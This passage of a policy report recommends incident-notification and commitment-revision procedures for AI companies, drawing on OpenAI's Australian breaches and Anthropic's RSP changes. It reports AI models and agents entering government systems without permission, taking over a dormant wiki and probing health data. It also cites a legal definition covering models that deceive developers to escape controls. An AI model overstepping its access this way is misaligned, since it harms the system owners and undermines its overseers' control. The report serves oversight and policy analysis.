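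Kwon gave a different reason for not contacting ministers. He said staff "were thinking about this as a technical situation" and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That explains their choice of contacts, and the search for facts explains the timing. OpenAI had a team in Australia, which ASD contacted on 16 September, so someone at the company presumably knew how to reach a minister's office. The released documents don't show whether the security staff in San Francisco had told that team. Kwon's account is plausible, but it is one executive's explanation after the event, and OpenAI has not published its internal messages from those 29 days.

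### A notification procedure

The author recommends the following procedure for any incident in which a company's model may have entered a government's systems without permission.

1. **The security officer on duty classifies the event.** It is "confirmed" if the evidence shows unauthorised access, "possible" if the evidence points that way but nobody has verified it, and "attempted" if the model tried and failed. The policy lead can ask for a higher class but not a lower one. If two people disagree, the higher class applies until they settle it.

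2. **The first written record starts the clock.** This can be a log entry or a message from any employee who suspects outside access. The company has 24 hours from then to notify the government of a confirmed or possible event. It reports attempts in a weekly batch.

3. **The head of security telephones the agency that owns the system and the national cyber agency.** The policy lead calls the responsible minister's office within the next hour. Both use the same written notice, and both keep calling until a person confirms that she has received it. An email to a public inbox doesn't count as notice.

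4. **The first notice separates what the company knows from what it hasn't checked.** It also suggests what the agency should do immediately and names someone who will answer the phone at any hour.

5. **Updates follow on a fixed schedule.** The company sends one every day until the agency has secured the system, then one a week until the investigation ends. If it finds a mistake, it corrects it the same day with everyone who received the original.

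A lawyer reviews the notice and checks which reporting laws apply, but she has to finish within the 24 hours.

The deadline for telling a government doesn't start when the company classifies the event, because a company can spend weeks arguing over a label. Reuters reported that OpenAI officials knew agents had taken over a dormant German wiki but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the activity didn't amount to a security incident, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. Whether or not that label was right, it meant outsiders heard about the episode from the press.

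OpenAI has since published rules for making such cases public. Under the framework, announced on 16 September, any employee can report a case, and senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether to investigate it, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Those leaders are well placed to judge a model's behaviour but less likely to know which minister is responsible for a statistics portal, so someone on the policy team needs to hear about a case before the leaders finish judging it.

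### The procedure applied to the Medicare incident

Suppose that OpenAI's security team first recorded the incident at 9 a.m. on Wednesday 12 August, Australian time, and already knew roughly what it would write in September. The officer on duty would classify the event as confirmed, and the company would have until 9 a.m. on Thursday to send something like this:

**Author's example: first notice to Services Australia, 13 August**

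- *What we know:* On 19 June, between about 4 and 5 a.m. in Canberra, a model we were testing entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service without permission. It read internal files and wrote at least one.
- *What we have not finished checking:* Whether it obtained credentials, personal information or patient records.
- *What we suggest:* Keep your logs, restrict access to the service, and replace any credentials stored there.
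- *Whom to call:* Our head of security, at any hour. She will send the technical details through whatever secure channel you choose.
- *Next update:* 9 a.m. on 14 August, even if we have learned nothing new.

This notice is less reassuring than the September email but would have been more useful. An agency that reads "no evidence" of stolen credentials has little reason to replace them. If the company says it hasn't finished checking, the agency can replace them as a precaution.

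In September, Services Australia took just over four days to shut down the portal after reading the email. At the same pace, it would have shut the portal on 17 August, 29 days earlier than it did. Gallagher's office would have heard on 13 August, five weeks before its first briefing. The call to ASD would also have meant that the agency's delay of several days in telling ASD mattered much less.

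The procedure would also have made a difference to the health institute. OpenAI says its agents failed to get past the institute's access controls and that what they downloaded appears to have been public. On that account, the incident would have counted as an attempt, and OpenAI would have reported it in the next weekly batch, by about 21 August.

### The New South Wales notice

OpenAI reported its next Australian case much faster. On 29 September it learned that a model had taken non-public fire statistics from a web application belonging to the New South Wales parks service. It told the state government and ASD two days later, on 1 October, and the state made the breach public the next day, according to Xinhua's *Australian state reports second OpenAI website breach* (2026) and Cybernews.

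The 48 hours run from when OpenAI discovered the access. The access itself took place in June, so the state heard about it 93 to 122 days later, depending on the day in June, compared with 83 days for Medicare. OpenAI deserves credit for cutting the time between discovery and notice from at least 29 days to two, but this did not shorten the months before anyone noticed the access.

The access was already three months old when OpenAI found it during its wider investigation of past activity, according to its statement quoted in The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*. KBC's report links the faster notice to new alarms that go off when a model in training uses the internet in a forbidden way, but those alarms can't have caught access that old. This case is therefore no evidence that the alarms work, though they may well shorten the next delay.

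OpenAI also spent the 48 hours on what it called an "urgent internal technical and legal review". Five days after the notice, Kwon promised that the company would in future notify the affected party "even if we don't fully understand the situation". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy is now to give immediate notice and regular updates. The New South Wales case falls between that promise and the earlier practice of investigating first. Two days is still reasonable if the intrusion is over and the system holds fire statistics, but it would be too long if the model might still be inside a hospital's network.

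### Deadlines in California and Europe

Australia had no specific duty to report AI incidents when these events happened. The government is considering one, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee they would welcome it. California's SB 53 and the EU Code already set deadlines for reporting incidents.

| Rule | Event | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services |
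| SB 53 | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovering the risk | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | As above |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days | As above |
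| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 days | As above |

The EU Code and SB 53 both allow a company's first report to be incomplete. Under the Code, the reporting deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, even if it doesn't yet know exactly what happened. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Under SB 53, the developer submits a short, plain description of the incident and can amend it later.

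The Medicare incident would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident under SB 53, which mostly limits the term to incidents involving death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has come about. The term also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Nothing published about the portal meets this definition. If the incident had counted, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it sent the email.

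The EU Code fits this incident better. If the portal had belonged to a European agency and the AI Office had considered the breach serious, the five-day deadline would have been 17 August, and OpenAI's email would have been 24 days late.

Neither rule would have helped Australia directly, because a company can report on time to California or the EU without telling the government whose computers its model entered. The safest course is to apply the shortest deadline everywhere and tell the affected government first. The 24-hour rule in the author's procedure does this, and it leaves the lawyer at least a day to prepare any formal report.

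A legal duty to notify the government doesn't guarantee that the notice arrives. In September 2025 the emergency call service of the Australian telephone company Optus failed, and reports have linked the failure to three deaths. Optus sent the mandatory notice to the wrong email address, and the government's communications department didn't learn of the outage for more than a day, according to The Nightly. The Independent reported that officials said they had told Optus about the change of address weeks earlier. A phone call would have exposed the mistake within minutes.

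### When early notice does harm

If companies report every suspicion within a day, agencies will receive many false alarms. OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents by early October and was still searching about 50 petabytes of records. Each notice burdens the recipient. Services Australia, for example, had analysts working overnight and took a public service offline.

A hypothetical example shows how sure a company should be before it sends a notice. Suppose an agency needs 20 staff hours to check a warning, and leaving a real intrusion for another week adds 400 hours of repair work. A single warning is worth sending if the chance that it is real exceeds 5%, because 5% of 400 is 20. But if a company sent many warnings at that level, 19 out of 20 would be false, and the agency would soon stop reading them carefully. The threshold for a "possible" event should therefore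 be higher, perhaps 25%, and a company can adjust it after comparing its past warnings with what agencies found.

False alarms can also be hard to tell from real incidents. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said in September that the models' dealings with the other three agencies appeared to be "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The next week, OpenAI disclosed that its model had received configuration details and operational logs from the crime statistics bureau's system. ABC later reported that hundreds of agents had tried for almost a week to access the health institute's data, according to Cybernews. The institute would presumably want to know about those attempts even if the agents obtained nothing private.

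Security is a weaker reason to delay notice than it first appears, because a first notice can leave out the technical details, as the example above does. Those details would help an attacker while the weakness is unrepaired, so the company shouldn't put them in a public inbox or a press release. It can send them once it knows who will receive them. Early notice matters because only the system's owner can repair the weakness, and the Medicare portal stayed online for 34 days after OpenAI had recorded the problem.

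Publication should therefore have its own timetable. OpenAI's September framework sets a target of six working days for simple cases and 12 for those that need a minor investigation, with no fixed limit for complex ones, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Cases that affect outsiders go on the slowest track. Someone in Gallagher's office read about these targets in the news and asked whether OpenAI was about to publish the Medicare breach. McDonald planned to seek a promise that OpenAI wouldn't publish it "without mutual agreement".

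A company shouldn't give a government that veto. Officials may want time to repair a system, but they may also want to avoid embarrassment, and the company may have to report the same facts to a regulator elsewhere. The company could instead offer to withhold technical details until the agency has repaired the system, and to wait up to 14 days before announcing that the incident occurred. In this case the government made its own announcement 14 days after the email.

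Much of the work for recipients is checking whether a message is genuine. Services Australia had to pick OpenAI's email out of an inbox that also received hoaxes. If the company and the government exchange names, telephone numbers and a way of confirming each other's identity before an incident, the agency can skip that step. The policy lead should keep the list, and the head of security should test it every three months by calling each number, including once in the middle of the recipient's night.

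## Revising or refusing a commitment

An incident may show that a company kept a commitment exactly as written but still protected nobody. That is a good reason to revise the commitment. But the company may also want to revise it because it has become expensive to keep or because a rival has ignored a similar one, and officials can't tell which reason applies from the new wording alone.

### Four reasons and the evidence for them

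**Author's proposal: what a company should show before it changes or refuses a commitment**

| Reason | Evidence | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| A test no longer measures the risk | Results from the old test and its replacement on the same models | Head of evaluations |
| A safeguard proves infeasible | What engineers tried, what it cost, and what they can do instead | Head of security or safeguards |
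| Competitors do not reciprocate | Rivals' capabilities and safeguards, and the risk the company would add | Evaluators for the models, policy lead for rivals' promises |
| A government asks for something unsafe | Failure rates in the intended use, and what would change the answer | Head of evaluations |

Anthropic's biology tests became less informative as its models improved. By February 2026 the models passed most of the tests the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that their risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

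A threshold can fail because its wording is unclear. In February 2026 Anthropic set a threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the rate of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic chose the first meaning.

In July, Anthropic also decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools doubled the pace of progress compared with people working alone, but overall progress was no faster than before. For example, AI capabilities might have advanced by 10 points a year in the past, while people working alone would now manage only 5 and AI tools would bring the total back to 10. Anthropic reasoned that this trend might well continue without accelerating. The argument is reasonable, but it settled an open question in the direction that makes the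 threshold harder to reach. Because Anthropic's remaining promises to delay a model apply only beyond this threshold, changing the definition also changed when the company might have to delay a model.

A company that claims a safeguard is infeasible needs a record of what its engineers tried. In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard they included. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic defined as people who have, or can request, access to the systems that handle model weights.

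The company argued that the extra protection was unnecessary because the biological threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting round safeguards, and few employees could steal a model. It did not say whether its engineers could have met the older standard in time. An official would want to know, because the company can drop an unnecessary safeguard but should delay or find a substitute if a necessary one isn't ready.

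Evidence about competitors is the hardest to get because they keep their best models and security arrangements secret. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to judge whether its clauses on competitors apply.

### The pledge to pause and its replacement

In September 2023, Anthropic committed in the first version of its safety framework, the RSP, to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build stronger models got ahead of its ability to make them safe. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote, it said that other companies having equally dangerous models would not be an excuse. The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe, when Anthropic might loosen its rules substantially after consulting governments.

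By May 2025, a footnote gave Anthropic more room to lower its safeguards. It could do so if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the ground that lowering its own would add little to the danger. Anthropic would then admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. The 2023 emergency clause had called for Anthropic to consult officials before loosening its rules, rather than lobby them afterwards.

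Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general duty to pause.

**Author's comparison of three versions**

| Subject | September 2023 | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to pause or delay | Whenever safeguards fall behind capabilities | Training pauses if the required security isn't ready | Only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Rivals with weaker safeguards | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | Anthropic need not pause alone |
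| Notice to governments | Consultation before an emergency loosening | Notice to a US body when a model needs more than the basic safeguards | No equivalent duty |

In the first situation, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the threshold for automating research, and clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, unless it comes to believe it has lost its lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, and Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

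Neither situation covers a close race in which one rival is careless, which is when a pause would hurt the company most. In April Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in other cases, and in its current text it says it "would strongly consider" doing so. Officials can learn something about the company's attitude from that wording, but they can't hold it to a promise to consider pausing.

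The new policy added requirements that Anthropic publish Risk Reports and a roadmap of safety goals, and that it publicly grade its own progress toward those goals. Anthropic calls the goals nonbinding but says it will try not to weaken one merely because it has failed to reach it.

Under the rules then in force, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had no veto. The two executives who would have had to order a pause were therefore also the ones who could propose abolishing the duty to pause. Anthropic did not mention the board's vote or the Trust's advice when it announced the rewrite.

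Anthropic gave reasons in its announcement: the thresholds had proved ambiguous, Washington had turned against regulation, and a company acting alone might find the strictest safeguards impossible. On the last point, it cited the research organisation RAND, which had called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

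The evidence for these reasons is uneven. Anthropic had run the biology tests and could describe their limits in detail. The arguments about infeasible safeguards and competitors were forecasts. Anthropic had never fully defined its higher safety levels, let alone tried and failed to reach them, and it acknowledged that the situation it feared with competitors had "not yet arisen".

Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that it was getting harder to rule out that its newest model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing that threshold required only the ASL-3 security already in force and a written case on misaligned behaviour, and Anthropic published a report on sabotage risk the same day. It therefore doesn't seem to have changed the rules to escape a pause. The next threshold would have required much more, so the company seems to have acted before it came into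 conflict with its own policy. This made the decision calmer but left outsiders without a concrete case to judge.

### Karnofsky and the critics

Holden Karnofsky, who had worked on the framework since early 2025, defended the rewrite in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He expected some readers to be upset that Anthropic was no longer binding itself in advance. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have gained a different impression.

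According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. A practical argument for his view is that if crossing a threshold stops the company's work, everyone who judges whether a model has crossed it has a reason to conclude that it hasn't. A company that can report a high risk without having to stop work may report it more honestly.

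His claim about the text is right for 2025 but much weaker for 2023, when the exception covered only an extreme emergency and a footnote ruled out the comparison with rivals. Readers of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong had a similar dispute about an earlier article on such commitments. One argued that a promise to delay "if needed" would be an odd way to say "unless other groups are not also delaying". But the article had included a warning that commitments might be too hard to enforce on everyone.

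For thezvi, the issue was trust. Anthropic had abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous, and Karnofsky, who argued for the change, had not worked there when the company made the commitment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. A commenter on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asked for a source showing that Yudkowsky had called the policy empty in advance.

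An older criticism is more useful to officials. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a LessWrong post written before the rewrite, argued that the RSP didn't strictly require a pause and that Anthropic had presented it in a way that misled people concerned with AI safety. If that was right, the company gave up less in 2026 than the headlines suggested, because it had promised less than many readers believed. An official who had read the footnotes in 2025 would have known that the promise was weaker.

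### Whether governments had relied on the pledge

In *UK AI Safety Summit*, written for the UK's 2023 summit, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a formal directive of its board and explained that missing a deadline would affect its ability to train models and ship products. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that the policy "helps satisfy" its 2023 White House commitments and its 2024 Seoul commitments, but version 3.0 of the policy mentions neither set of commitments.

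Anthropic says the principles behind such policies also informed California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code. But none of them copies Anthropic's promise to pause.

Signatories to the Seoul commitments agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic may go ahead despite a high absolute risk if its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust accept that the model adds little to the risk already posed by rivals. The company could reply that the Seoul commitments let each signatory set its own thresholds and take account of changing circumstances, but its announcement did not address whether the new policy is consistent with them.

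Governments received Anthropic's pledge to pause as proof that it was keeping other promises, and some based laws on the same idea. But no public document shows an official choosing a weaker rule, or skipping a test, because of the pledge. Before a company changes such a pledge, it should search its claims register for every government to which it has cited the existing version.

### OpenAI's clause on competitors

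OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 still requires safeguards but allows the company to lower them if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

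OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's current approach in one respect, because it requires an actual event, whereas Anthropic removed its general duty in anticipation of one. But "more protective than the rival's" is a weak requirement. If OpenAI's filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's blocks 90%, OpenAI could lower its rate to 91% and still meet that condition, though nine times as many dangerous requests would get through. The clause relies on its condition on overall risk to prevent this, and OpenAI's own staff judge whether the company meets that condition. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, so officials should ask whether it will keep the clause.

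### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Two days after version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic refused the US Defense Department's demand to use the company's models for all lawful purposes. In a public statement on 26 February 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

He objected to autonomous weapons partly on technical grounds, arguing that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets with no human involved. He said the department had not accepted an offer of joint research to improve them. He did not rule out such weapons permanently. He objected to surveillance on ethical grounds because he considered it incompatible with democratic values, even where the law did not yet account for what AI could do with commercially available records. Both objections involved a contractual dispute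 over whether a supplier may limit a lawful use.

Officials replied that the department had no interest in either use, and that domestic mass surveillance was already illegal. They also said they would not let a private company decide how the armed forces operated. That position has force because a commander can't pause an operation to negotiate with a supplier, and voters can remove a government but not a chief executive.

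On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. The government argued in court that the company might disable or alter its models during operations. Anthropic needed separate witnesses for the negotiations and the technology, because neither witness could have covered both. Sarah Heck, its policy chief, described the negotiations to the court, and Thiyagu Ramasamy, who ran its public-sector business, declared that the company could not access a model running on a classified network.

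On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures and found that Anthropic was likely to prove they were unlawful retaliation for its public criticism. She accepted that the department could choose another supplier. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under a different law. Both rulings were preliminary, and neither court decided whether the models were reliable enough for weapons.

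OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on the night of 27 February. According to the terms it published, the department could use its models for all lawful purposes, but could not have them independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy required human control. OpenAI said the contract locked in those laws and policies as they stood at the time. It also relied on technical limits. It would run the models only in the cloud, keep its own safeguards on them and involve its cleared staff.

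After criticism, OpenAI announced amendments on 2 March. The new text barred intentional surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data, and required a further agreement for intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency. These terms were closer to Anthropic's on surveillance, though the meaning of "intentional" is open to dispute. The companies still differed on weapons, because OpenAI's limit depended on existing government rules, while Anthropic wanted to set its own limit.

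Amodei's statement contained no error rate, and a technical refusal is more persuasive with one. If evaluators find that a model misidentifies one vehicle in 1,000, and the system would make 5,000 identifications a day, the department can expect about five errors a day and discuss what rate it would accept and how to test for it. Evaluators shouldn't have to supply an error rate for the surveillance objection, because greater accuracy wouldn't remove it. The policy lead should present the two refusals separately, so that officials know better engineering could resolve only the technical one.

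### A procedure for revision

SB 53 sets minimum requirements for changing the frameworks it covers. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It can therefore weaken a safeguard on 1 March and publish the justification on 31 March, without the state's approval. Since Anthropic handles SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, the rule may not apply to changes to the RSP.

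The author recommends a stricter procedure for any change that weakens a commitment to a government:

1. **The technical owner writes down the reason.** She names which of the four reasons applies and attaches the evidence. If the real reason is cost, she says so.
2. **Someone independent challenges it.** The reviewer must not work on the product that would benefit, and may come from outside the company. Her objections stay attached to the proposal.
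3. **The body that approved the original approves the change.** If the board adopted the promise, two executives can't remove it by reinterpreting a definition.
4. **The policy lead notifies each affected government 30 days before the change.** She sends the evidence with the new text. Officials can object but have no veto, unless the original agreement gave them one.
5. **Interim safeguards stay in place.** The old rule applies until the new one takes effect, and to any model already in its final tests. If the old safeguard has stopped working, engineers substitute a stronger restriction, such as limiting who can use the model.
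6. **The company publishes both texts side by side.** It marks each duty as kept, strengthened, weakened or removed.

A change that strengthens a safeguard can take effect at once, with the paperwork afterwards.

The February rewrite would have met part of this standard. Anthropic explained its reasons at length, and its rules required the board's approval. But it announced the new policy on the day it took effect, and its version list has no marked-up comparison for version 3.0, though it has one for each of the four later revisions. The text changed so much that a marked-up copy would have been nearly unreadable, which is a good reason to compare the duties in the two versions rather than the wording.

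### Do revisable commitments bind anyone?

If a company can rewrite a promise whenever keeping it becomes burdensome, officials may reasonably treat the promise as a description of the company's current plans. Anthropic's history offers some support for this view. After two of the lapses it reported in 2024, it relaxed the rules it had failed to meet. It extended the permitted interval between evaluations from three months to six and dropped a promised safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective computing power.

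Yet both changes had a sound technical explanation. The shorter interval had pushed staff into frequent, hurried tests when they needed time to improve their methods. Anthropic also admitted that nobody could predict the margin with confidence, so a company bound to the old text would have kept publishing a figure that its own evaluators didn't believe. A fixed promise can therefore do harm, because officials keep relying on a test that its evaluators no longer trust.

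A revisable promise can also change what a company does. Anthropic says the RSP pushed it to build better filters against biological and chemical misuse and to have its ASL-3 safeguards working by May 2025. This is the company's own account, but it did build the safeguards while it was free to amend the policy.

The objection to revising a commitment is strongest when the revision removes the consequence as well as the test. Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 80 of 100 hacking tasks. Its last two models solved 96 and 97, so the test can no longer distinguish between them, and the evaluators propose a harder one. On the new tasks, the same models solve 31 and 58. If the company may set the new threshold after seeing those scores, it can choose 60 and release both models without the safeguards the original commitment required.

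The evaluators should therefore propose the threshold before they run the new test, and explain what a model at that level could do in a real attack. Both existing models keep their safeguards until an independent reviewer agrees that the old test overstated the danger. This gives officials a better test without letting the company use it to avoid acting on a result it already has.
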